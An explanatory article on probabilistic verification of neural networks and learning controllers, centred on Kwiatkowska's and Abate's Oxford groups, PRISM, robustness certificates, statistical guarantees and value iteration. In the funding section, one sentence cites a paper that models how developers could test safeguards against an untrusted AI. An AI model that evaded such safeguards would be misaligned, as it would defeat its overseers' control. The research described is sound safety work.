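# Probabilistic verification of neural networks and learning controllers at Oxford

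## What is verified, and what counts as a guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematics, usually with the help of a program, to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers first developed it for circuits, protocols and conventional software. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their rules. Their behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and it may include errors that nobody thought to look for. Two groups in Oxford's computer science department, led by Marta Kwiatkowska and Alessandro Abate, develop verification methods for these networks and for controllers that learn. When they cannot prove that a failure is impossible, they try to bound its probability.

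### Networks, classifiers and controllers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns another list. It computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The most common such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases so that the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights and biases then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary but very large formula.

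Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. With r standing for ReLU, its layers are:

z₁ = r(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = r(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = r(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = r(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) makes z₁ and z₂ equal to 1, z₃ equal to 4 and z₄ equal to 1, so the outputs are 4 and −9. A classifier treats each output as the score of a label and picks the label with the highest score, which here is the first. The second label can tie with the first but never beat it. Testing inputs one at a time could not prove this, because there are infinitely many, but a short argument can. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero, which makes y₁ at least zero and y₂ at most zero. Verification programs look for arguments of this kind in networks where nobody could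 see the answer by inspection.

A controller (or policy) is also a function, but it works in a loop. It reads the current state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, and returns an action. That action and outside disturbances produce a new state, which the controller reads next. Abate (2025) calls such controllers state-feedback functions in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. Unlike a classifier's error, which affects only one answer, a controller's error can put the car in a state where the next decision is harder. Requirements therefore concern whole trajectories, and a proof needs a description of the environment as well as of the network.

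### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still label it the same way, but the network changes its answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a case in which turning one pixel of a dashboard-camera image green changes a classifier's answer from red light to green light. They concede that this example is arguably artificial, and also give a physical one, in which someone had altered the digit 3 on a traffic sign.

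"Slightly" needs a measure. Take an image of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and change it from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.9). The pixels have moved by 0.3 and 0.4. Three distances are in common use:

- L1 adds the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L-infinity takes the largest single change: 0.4.

A norm ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it. For an image with two pixels, the ball is a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L-infinity. At the same radius, a changed image can lie inside the square but outside the other two shapes. A radius is therefore of little use without its norm, and the differences between the three distances can grow with the number of pixels. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is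 2.8 and the L1 distance is 78.4.

A network is locally robust at an image if every image within a given distance of it gets the same label. A robustness certificate proves this. The maximum safe radius is the distance from the image to its nearest adversarial example, so a certificate gives a lower bound on the radius, and the distance to any adversarial example gives an upper bound. A certificate covers only one image and its neighbours, so a new photograph needs its own certificate.

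*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by three conditions: the changed input is close to the original, the network labels the two differently, and a person would label them the same. No program can ask a person about infinitely many images, so in practice a small ball around the original input replaces the person's judgement, on the assumption that people see no difference between images that lie very close together. This is reasonable for tiny radii, but rain on a windscreen can change many pixels by a large amount without changing which way the road bends. The survey cites a driving network that steered left instead of right after someone added rain to the image. A certificate for a small ball would not have covered that case.

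### Chance, choice and requirements over time

Systems that act in a loop are usually modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent chooses actions and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares, one of which is the goal and another a hazard. In one square, the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

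A policy fixes which action the robot takes, possibly depending on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so every event, such as reaching the goal within ten steps, has a definite probability. One can then ask whether a requirement holds under every possible policy, which is a worst-case question, or whether some policy can be found that meets it. However a program computes the probabilities, somebody had to supply the 0.6.

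Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), joins simple statements that are true or false at each moment, using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and a few temporal operators: G for always, F for eventually, X for at the next step, and U for until. Much of ordinary driving can be described this way. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) includes requirements such as always staying in lane and eventually turning left. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) translates an article of China's traffic regulations on lanes with a red signal into an "always" formula about the stop line.

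Here is a requirement in words: whenever the light is red, the car stands still until the light is green, and sooner or later it reaches its destination. In LTL:

G(red → (stop U green)) ∧ F goal

Both halves of the formula follow patterns in a list of driving rules in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023). The formula differs from what most people would mean, and a verifier won't detect the difference because it checks only the formula. "Until" in LTL requires that the second event does happen, so if a faulty light stays red forever, the formula is false however well the car behaves. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a car satisfies F goal however late it arrives; a bounded version of F, which limits the number of steps, fixes this. A moving car also cannot stop the instant a light turns red, which is presumably why the same list has a separate rule for the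 approach: slow down when a red light lies ahead, and stop if it is red at the next step.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trajectory. To account for chance, one bounds the probability that the formula holds. In the notation of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, P≥0.8 [F≤10 goal] means that under all policies the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. Such bounds come from a second logic, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). The P operator can also express a query instead of a bound. In a robotics example from *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the query is for the policy with the highest probability of inspecting three sensors, in any order, while avoiding a given place.

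### Testing, proof and statistics

Testing runs the system on chosen cases. It needs few resources and works on networks of any size, and any failure it finds is real. However, a system that passes every test may still fail on inputs that were not tested.

A proof covers the whole stated set of inputs if the method behind it is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict of safe or unsafe. A method can have either property without the other. Suppose a program searches the norm ball for an adversarial example and declares the network safe if it finds none. It always reaches a verdict, but it is unsound because the search may miss an example. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) classifies attack methods this way. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but incomplete,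 and it is useless in practice.

Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a region that contains every output the network could produce from inputs in the ball. If the whole region is safe, the network is safe on that ball. If part of the region is unsafe, the verifier returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is unsafe, since the region may simply be too loose. Complete methods avoid this result, but the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the running time of every known complete method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

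A statistical guarantee starts from random samples, as a test may, but comes with a calculated limit on the chance of being wrong. Suppose an engineer simulates n independent drives and finds that a share p̂ of them meets the requirement. The true probability is p. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the two lie more than ε apart:

Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

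n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The numerator is ln(40), or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.005. The quotient is 737.8, so 738 drives are enough. If 701 of them succeed, the estimate is 0.95, and the engineer can report with 95% confidence that the true probability is between 0.90 and 1. *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual for PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, lists this formula as one of four methods.

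The formula does not depend on the size of the system, so sampling is appealing when a model is too large to analyse exactly. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the number of drives, to 1,521. Reducing the error takes many more. At 95% confidence, halving the error to 0.025 takes 2,952 drives, and an error of 0.001 takes more than 1.8 million. This matters for safety because an estimate accurate only to within 0.05 cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in thirty.

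The same arithmetic applies to real-world mileage. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that Abate co-authored, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) remark that a vehicle which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. A million clean miles is weak evidence for this, because a vehicle whose failures occur independently at exactly that rate still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Being 95% confident that the rate is lower takes about three million failure-free miles. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and they give the counterexample of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

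Sampling can also mislead through the choice of policy or the formula for the confidence interval. An MDP can be sampled only once a policy is fixed. If the user supplies none, PRISM picks actions uniformly at random and displays a warning, so the result describes a robot that acts at random and does not bound the worst case. As for the formula, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) finds that many tools either lack the guarantee claimed for them or draw more samples than necessary, and that the failures often come from intervals based on the central limit theorem. The width of such an interval is proportional to the spread observed in the samples. After a hundred runs without a crash, that spread is zero, so the textbook calculation gives a crash probability of exactly zero with no margin of error.

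### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

A claim such as "safe with probability 0.95" can mean at least four things in this field.

The probability in a guarantee may describe chance in the environment, as with the robot that moves east six times in ten. About one run in twenty then goes wrong, and further study of the system will not change that. Abate calls this uncertainty aleatoric and contrasts it with epistemic uncertainty, the lack of knowledge that more data could in principle reduce.

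Uncertainty about a network's weights is epistemic, because many settings of the weights fit the same training data. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of the fixed numbers an ordinary network has. A probability of 0.95 here means that 95% of the networks drawn from this distribution are robust at the tested image. If an engineer draws one network and installs it in a car, that network is either robust at the image or not, and the result is the same on every drive.

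The randomness may also come from the policy. A randomised policy chooses between actions at random by design, with probabilities the designer knows exactly. A deterministic policy does just as well for most questions about a single MDP, but it may do worse against an opponent who could exploit a predictable move.

Finally, 0.95 may be the confidence level from sampling, which means that the sampling procedure gives a correct interval at least 95% of the time, not that the car avoids crashing 95% of the time.

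A single result can combine these meanings. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the probability, over the weights, that an adversarial example exists in a given set of inputs. They draw whole networks at random and run a deterministic verifier on each. With ε and δ both at 0.075, Hoeffding's formula gives a sample size of 292 networks. The result is a probability over weights, estimated with a confidence level that comes from the sampling, while the check on each network is worst-case. Sampling the inputs would give a far weaker guarantee, because adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space. If they took up a billionth of the set, 738 random images would have less than one chance in a million of hitting any.

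Some uncertainty is not assigned a probability. Kwiatkowska's (2025) talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* models the pedestrian in a crossing scenario as an opponent with full information, so that the analysis covers the worst a pedestrian could do.

### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

Once the requirement itself is clear, four questions fix what a guarantee is worth.

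1. About which object? A certificate for a camera's classifier does not extend to the car that carries it. Even for the classifier alone, verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds them, and Szász and colleagues prove that a sound result about the first need not hold for the second.
2. Over which inputs or states? The answer may be a small ball around one image, every state in a region, or whatever a random generator happened to produce.
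3. Under which model of the world? Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly a flawed model eats into a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. One chance in a thousand per step, over 500 steps, reduces certainty to about 61%.
4. With what confidence? A sound proof has no sampling error, so the doubt that remains concerns the verifier's own code. A statistical guarantee needs both its numbers, ε and δ, because 99.9% confidence in an estimate that may be off by 0.05 is compatible with a failure rate that no regulator would accept.

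## The two Oxford groups, their funding and their people

Kwiatkowska and Abate came to neural networks from different fields. Kwiatkowska is a computer scientist whose early projects were on randomised algorithms and communication protocols, which move between separate states. Abate trained in control engineering, where quantities such as speed and temperature vary continuously. Many of their methods still reflect this difference, and some of the two groups' joint papers combine the two traditions.

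### Kwiatkowska and PRISM

Kwiatkowska worked at the University of Birmingham from 1994 and moved to Oxford in 2007, according to the Wikipedia article *Marta Kwiatkowska*. Development of PRISM, the program for analysing probabilistic models, began in 1998, while she was at Birmingham, and the first public release came in 2001, according to *PRISM*, a talk on its history by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024). David Parker created the program as part of his doctoral thesis and still leads its development. Kwiatkowska and Gethin Norman are its other long-standing authors.

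When the three won the Haifa Verification Conference's award in 2016, Kwiatkowska was at Oxford, Norman at Glasgow and Parker still at Birmingham, according to the University of Oxford's *PRISM creators win the 2016 HVC Award*. Parker joined Oxford's computer science department in September 2022. Norman has kept his post at Glasgow but is also a senior research fellow at Oxford under Kwiatkowska, according to his University of Oxford staff page, *Gethin Norman*.

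PRISM's early users studied randomised protocols, including the one Bluetooth devices use to find each other. Its developers then added new kinds of model as users asked for them: real-time systems in 2011, games between several decision makers in 2013, and, from 2020, models whose probabilities are uncertain. In 2024 PRISM won a test-of-time award from ETAPS, a European group of conferences on software science. More than 850 papers relate to it, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues class 375 of them as case studies. There is less evidence of use in industry. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Academic team behind preeminent software tool recognised with ETAPS award*, lists three companies: Fujitsu for cloud computing, Honeywell for fault-tolerant designs and TRW Automotive for airbag safety.

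Kwiatkowska remains Professor of Computing Systems at Oxford and holds a part-time chair at the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*. The society gave her its Milner Award in 2018 and elected her a fellow in 2019.

### Two European grants

The largest grants on record for Kwiatkowska's group are two Advanced Grants from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, which awards them to established scientists. One of them, VERIWARE, ran from 1 May 2010 to 30 April 2016, and CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists an EU contribution of €2,060,360. The project studied "everyware", or software embedded in everyday objects. Its final report, summarised in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, opens with an imagined family morning in which a child has a personalised pacemaker, a robot lays the breakfast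 table and a drone delivers milk. In 2014 the ERC also funded a one-year project of Kwiatkowska's on tools for pacemaker software.

The second grant, FUN2MODEL (project 834115), moved the group's main funding to deep learning. Its name contrasts "function-based" systems, such as image classifiers, which only map inputs to answers, with "model-based" systems, which represent the world, other agents and their own goals, and reason about the effects of their actions. In the proposal, as published in CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, Kwiatkowska argued that earlier work on robustness covered only simple properties of function-based systems, and undertook to extend guarantees to agents that make decisions and interact with people.

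The grant was worth €2,417,891. *FUN2MODEL*, a copy of the EU's open data from Opendata, web and dolomites, lists €2,301,594 for Oxford and €116,296 for Birmingham, where Parker, the project's external collaborator, then worked. The project was originally due to run from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024. By March 2022 the end date had moved to September 2025 with the same budget, according to the Spanish trade site Casadomo (2022), which cited CORDIS. Over six years, the grant averages about €400,000 a year.

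That is a modest sum beside the budgets of companies that build large models, but it mattered a great deal to a group of this size. A University of Oxford staff list from about 2021 shows nine doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers under Kwiatkowska. Six of the thirteen were associated with FUN2MODEL. The project's publication list, CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, has more than a hundred items, including ten doctoral theses, nine from Oxford and one from Birmingham. The items extend well beyond neural network verification to causal inference, fairness and models of human trust.

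The project's objectives were broader still. In *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the CORDIS progress report for October 2022 to March 2024, the team describe "strong AI", able to match human intelligence, as the kind of system that needs such guarantees. Most of the results they report are narrower: robustness guarantees for particular networks, algorithms for games, and a trust game that people played against a bot. The team present these as foundations, which seems fair.

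Other funders covered the more than three years between the two ERC grants. They included the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British public funder in these fields, which paid for the Mobile Autonomy programme on self-driving vehicles from 2015 to 2020.

Kwiatkowska's role in more recent grants is smaller. She is a co-investigator on an EPSRC project on the mathematical foundations of intelligence, which runs from 2024 to 2029 and which its members call an "Erlangen Programme" for AI. She is also an associate partner in ELSA, a European network on secure and safe AI, and a partner in an EPSRC project on AI in financial services; both were due to end in 2026. ELSA paid for Pedro Orvalho, a researcher in automated verification, to visit her from October to December 2025 (Orvalho, 2025, *ELSA Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!*).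 A second network, ELIAS, funded another visit in May and June 2026 (Orvalho, 2026, *ELIAS Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!*). Both of these small grants supported work on verifying robots that rely on large language models, which suggests that the group's interests are moving in that direction.

### Abate and OXCAV

According to his biographical page at Oxford, Alessandro Abate began his career in electrical engineering at the University of Padua. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007 under the control theorist Shankar Sastry, then worked on systems biology with Claire Tomlin in Stanford's aeronautics department. From 2009 to mid-2013 he was an assistant professor at the Delft University of Technology, where he led a research group on verification and control, before moving to Oxford.

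His best-known early paper, *Reachability Analysis of Controlled Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, appeared in 2006 at the conference Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), and dates from his time as a doctoral student. A stochastic hybrid system combines continuous quantities, discrete switches and chance, as in a house where the temperature drifts at random and a thermostat turns the heating on and off. In 2024 the conference gave the paper its test-of-time award, which honours work that opened new directions of research. Abate still studies the probability that such a system stays safe or reaches a goal, but the controller, and sometimes the model, may now be a neural network.

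Abate leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV). Its members work on verifying and controlling complex systems, using models built from first principles or learned from data, and they apply the results to energy systems, autonomous machines and biology. They also publish software, including Fossil 2.0 by Alec Edwards, Andrea Peruffo and Abate, which won a prize for repeatability at HSCC in 2024.

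Abate's group may not be an Oxford group for much longer. Cambridge elected him its Professor of Control Engineering from 6 April 2026 (Cambridge University Reporter, *Vacancies, appointments, etc*, 2026). St Hugh's, his Oxford college, expects him to stay with it until the end of 2027, so the two affiliations seem to overlap (St Hugh's College, *St Hugh's Fellow elected to the Professorship of Control Engineering at Cambridge*, 2026). At Cambridge he is to start a research initiative that joins control theory to formal methods, logic and automata theory. Its intended application is "modern agentic AI", meaning AI systems that act with some independence (University of Cambridge, *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering*).

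### Joint work and outside partners

Kwiatkowska and Abate co-wrote four of the publications on FUN2MODEL's list. One is a 2021 survey of game-theoretic verification for systems with many agents. The other three, from 2020, 2021 and 2024, give guarantees for a learned model's step-by-step predictions, first with Gaussian processes (a statistical method for learning functions) and then with Bayesian neural networks. Luca Laurenti and Andrea Patane co-wrote all three, so the two groups' work on learned models depended heavily on the same junior researchers.

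Parker has become at least as important a link. He and Abate co-wrote four more items on the list without Kwiatkowska, the latest two in 2025 and 2026. The subject suits both men because Abate reduces continuous, noisy systems to finite ones, and Parker's PRISM analyses finite models whose probabilities lie in ranges. The first of these papers, *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, won a distinguished paper award in 2022 at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Thom Badings and Nils Jansen, who co-wrote it, were then at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and both later wrote more papers with Abate.

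Other partnerships also follow particular people. Kwiatkowska and later Parker worked at Birmingham, which had its own share of FUN2MODEL. Abate has continued to publish with Manuel Mazo of Delft since leaving that university. Lu Feng of the University of Virginia co-wrote six of the papers listed for FUN2MODEL, mostly with Parker. Several of these are about how a robot or an automated car should plan when people are involved, including how to account for passengers' trust in the car.

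### Former members

Xiaowei Huang, who worked with Kwiatkowska on the safety of image classifiers, moved to Liverpool, which became a second British centre for much the same research. The University of Liverpool's *Verification Group* lists him on an EPSRC project about guarding neural networks that ran from 2021 to 2024. He was also the first author of the 2018 survey of neural network safety, whose co-authors included Wenjie Ruan and Min Wu, also from Kwiatkowska's circle.

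Several of Kwiatkowska's students wrote theses on robustness, each for a different kind of model:

| Researcher | Subject of Oxford thesis | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Min Wu | Deep neural networks | 2020 |
| Andrea Patane | Gaussian processes | 2021 |
| Matthew Wicker | Bayesian neural networks | 2022 |
| Emanuele La Malfa | Language processing | 2023 |

Wu stayed on as a research associate until 2021, on a project funded by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Patane was a research associate on FUN2MODEL from 2020 to 2023. Laurenti has kept working with Abate, and they published together on the control of noisy systems as recently as 2025.

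On Abate's side, Mirco Giacobbe moved to Birmingham, where he leads a project on supermartingale certificates, a kind of proof about random systems. He had earlier written *Neural Abstractions* (2022) with Abate and Edwards. Hosein Hasanbeig worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The *Abate, Alessandro* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists five papers that Hasanbeig and Abate published together between 2021 and 2024.

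### Who pays

Public science agencies have paid for most of this work. The University of Oxford's *Research Projects* lists 22 completed projects for Kwiatkowska between 1998 and 2020. EPSRC funded nine of them and the ERC three. The others include an EU collaboration and projects funded by medical research councils, the Oxford Martin School, Microsoft Research (one grant) and the American defence research agency DARPA (one grant). QinetiQ, a British defence company, shared the cost of another with a government department. Parker's own list adds a second DARPA project and one on neural networks for cyber security, which the British intelligence agency GCHQ sponsored through its National Cyber Security Centre.

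Neither list includes a foundation or charity devoted to AI safety. For most of the period this means little, because hardly any such funders existed and the projects were about protocols, sensors and software. The absence is more informative for the years after 2016, when the group had turned to neural networks but still got most of its funding from the ERC and EPSRC.

The clearest example of AI safety funding is a recent grant to Abate. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up in 2023 to fund high-risk research, supports his project SAINT, on the formal certification of AI agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists it as active within Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on using AI to model and verify critical systems. Giacobbe's project at Birmingham belongs to the same programme. The £59 million covers many teams, so it is a poor guide to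 the size of either award. ARIA is also a public body, so its grant changes the purpose of Abate's funding more than its source.

Private money also supports the work, at least in training. Abate co-directs a doctoral centre in the fundamentals of AI that bears the name of the Ellison Institute of Technology, founded by Larry Ellison of Oracle. He also has a profile page, *Alessandro Abate*, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, but it describes his interests and does not record a grant. In it he calls it "perhaps draconian" to think of existential risks at present, and he bases his concern on aircraft, spacecraft and critical infrastructure, where engineers already have to show that a system is safe.

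Abate's ties to AI safety researchers are older than the ARIA programme. His student Joar Skalse, a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, co-wrote 11 of Abate's 39 papers in the ML Anthology index, the first in 2022. Most are about whether a system can work out what people want from their behaviour, or what goes wrong when its reward is slightly off. One won an outstanding paper award at AAAI in 2023. In 2024 Abate also wrote a paper with Charlie Griffin and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The paper uses games to model how developers could evaluate safeguards against an untrusted AI.

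## How PRISM computes the probability that a system behaves correctly

Probabilistic model checking takes a model of a system and a requirement in temporal logic, and computes the probability that the system meets the requirement. Unlike simulation, it covers every state the model can reach. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the earliest algorithms date from the 1980s, when researchers had difficulty proving randomised algorithms correct. PRISM automates the whole calculation, and a model with three states is enough to show each step.

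### The model and the property

A robot has to reach a goal without crashing, and it has two actions. "Fast" reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. "Slow" leaves the robot where it is with probability 0.5, reaches the goal with probability 0.48 and crashes with probability 0.02. In PRISM's language, this MDP looks as follows:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = start, 1 = goal, 2 = crash
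  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.48:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
label "goal" = s=1;
```

Each line that starts with square brackets is a command. The condition before the arrow determines when the command applies, and the part after it lists the possible new values of s with their probabilities. Both "fast" and "slow" apply at the start, and the model does not specify which one is taken. Larger models have one module for each component. According to the PRISM manual, a module can read every module's variables but can change only its own.

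The requirement may be a formula of PCTL. In this logic, every temporal operator stands directly inside a probability operator P, and the result is true or false in each state. One P can therefore contain another:

P≥0.9 [F P≤0.01 [F≤100 crash]]

This formula means that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually reaches a state from which the chance of a crash in the next hundred steps is at most 0.01. A model checker first finds and marks the states where the inner formula holds, then computes the probability of reaching a marked state.

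PCTL cannot directly express the probability of visiting two places in either order, because that takes two temporal operators inside one P. PRISM also accepts LTL, which allows this. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues describe the usual method in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. It combines the model with an automaton that records how much of the formula the run has already satisfied. This turns the question back into one about reaching certain states, so most of a model checker's work is computing reachability. For the robot, the query is Pmax=? [F "goal"], the highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy.

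### Value iteration

PRISM starts from the initial state, applies every command that fits, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. For the robot, this produces three states. PRISM then searches the resulting graph for states where the probability is certain. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash, so PRISM only has to calculate the probability for the initial state.

Write V(s) for the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s, and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For every state whose answer is still open, V satisfies the Bellman equation:

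V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The value of a state is thus the average value of its successors under the best action. With x for the value of the start, the robot's equation is:

x = max(0.9, 0.5x + 0.48)

Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. Setting x to 0 on the right gives 0.9, from "fast". Substituting 0.9 gives 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93, from "slow". The next values are 0.945 and 0.9525, and each round halves the distance to 0.96, the solution of x = 0.5x + 0.48.

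The nth iterate is also the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. With one step left, "fast" is better because it succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.48 for "slow". With two steps left, the robot should choose "slow" and then, if it is still at the start, "fast", which succeeds with probability 0.93. Without a deadline, it should always choose "slow", which succeeds with probability 0.96 but takes two steps on average instead of one.

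The lowest probability of reaching the goal under any policy is 0.9, when the robot always chooses "fast". The formula P≥0.95 [F goal] checks this worst case, so it is false for this model even though another policy achieves 0.96. A designer usually wants the maximum probability and the policy that achieves it, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift in recent years towards using model checking to find such policies. In one of their examples, engineers used it to plan how underwater vehicles collect data from sensors, and the resulting policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial.

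Two other methods solve the same equation. Policy iteration starts with some policy, say always "fast", and computes its value, 0.9. Taking one "slow" step first would raise this to 0.93, so the method switches to always "slow", computes its value, 0.96, and stops because no other choice improves on it. Linear programming finds the smallest x that is at least 0.9 and at least 0.5x + 0.48. It is the only one of the three with a known polynomial-time guarantee, but Hartmanns and colleagues found in their experiments that variants of value iteration are a sensible default.

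### Stopping too soon

Value iteration approaches its limit but may never reach it, so PRISM needs a stopping rule. By default, according to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, it stops once the largest relative change in any state's value is below one part in a million. This works for the robot because the last change always equals the remaining distance to the limit.

In other models the values can change very slowly. Suppose the modeller divides time into much shorter steps, so that "slow" leaves the robot in place with probability 0.99999, reaches the goal with probability 0.0000096 and crashes with probability 0.0000004. The goal is still 24 times as likely as a crash, so the correct answer remains 0.96. The first iterate is 0.9, as before, but the second is 0.9000006. The change is below the threshold, so plain value iteration stops there, with an error of almost 0.06.

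Haddad and Monmege drew attention to this problem in 2014 with a small model designed to cause it. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a version with 41 states. The correct answer is 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

Ordinary models were much less affected. Baier and colleagues, including Parker, tested 294 combinations of model and property from PRISM's own benchmark suite, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ on the absolute change. The error exceeded 10⁻⁶ in 67 cases, but no probability was wrong by more than 0.001. The worst case was a randomised consensus protocol whose maximum expected number of steps is 3,267. With the threshold on relative change, value iteration gave 3,262.69. However, the team also came across a model of an error handler, not designed to cause errors in value iteration,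 for which value iteration gave 0.328597 and a sound method gave 0.687089.

The sound method was interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. For the original robot, the upper run starts from 1:

| Round | From below | From above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.9525 | 0.9625 | 0.01 |

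The true value always lies between the two values, so the error can't exceed the gap between them. In the model with short time steps, the gap is still about 0.1 after one round, and reducing it to one in a million takes more than a million rounds. PRISM stops after 10,000 rounds by default and reports an error instead of an answer, which is safer than giving a wrong answer.

If the robot also has a third action, "wait", which always leaves it in place, the equation becomes x = max(0.9, 0.5x + 0.48, x), and every number from 0.96 to 1 satisfies it. The lower run still converges to 0.96, but the upper run stays at 1. Before the upper run, the program must therefore find groups of states in which the system could stay forever and merge each group into a single state, removing the actions that keep the system inside it.

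*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another way to compute safe bounds. The method computes the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps, and uses this to bound how far the current values can be from the true ones.

PRISM has included interval iteration since version 4.4 in July 2017, according to the news page on its website. It remains optional, although Baier and colleagues found that the extra computation was usually modest. It is worth switching on for anyone who wants to present PRISM's output as a guarantee. Even then, rounding errors remain because PRISM calculates with limited precision.

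Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but rounding errors affect them too. Hartmanns and colleagues added a decision at each step of Haddad and Monmege's model and gradually made the model longer. Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, gave wrong answers beyond length 18 at its default settings, and policy iteration did so beyond length 20. Exact arithmetic with fractions gave the right answers but took longer.

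### State explosion

In the manual's introductory example, two processes share a resource. Each is idle, waiting or using the resource, and they may not both use it at once, so eight of the nine combinations are reachable. Twenty such processes have about 3.5 billion combinations, of which 11.5 million are reachable if only one process may use the resource at a time. Each new component multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion.

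One remedy is to merge states that behave alike. If the twenty processes are identical and the property does not refer to a particular one, the model only needs to record how many are waiting and whether one is using the resource. This leaves 41 states, though few real systems are regular enough to be reduced this much.

Symbolic storage exploits weaker regularities. It writes each state as a string of bits and represents the table of transition probabilities as a graph of yes-or-no questions about those bits. Each path through the graph ends at a probability. The program stores identical parts of the graph only once and leaves out questions whose answers make no difference. The resulting graph, called a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD), can be tiny compared with the table.

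The calculated values are harder to compress than the model because they may differ in every state. PRISM's *Computation engines* describes four engines that differ in how they store the model and these values. The default "hybrid" engine stores the model as a diagram and the values in an ordinary array. The fully symbolic engine uses diagrams for both and can handle far larger models if they are regular and contain few distinct probabilities. A third engine builds the model as a diagram and then converts it to a table, which is usually faster but takes more memory. The "explicit" engine uses no diagrams, so its performance is the easiest to predict.

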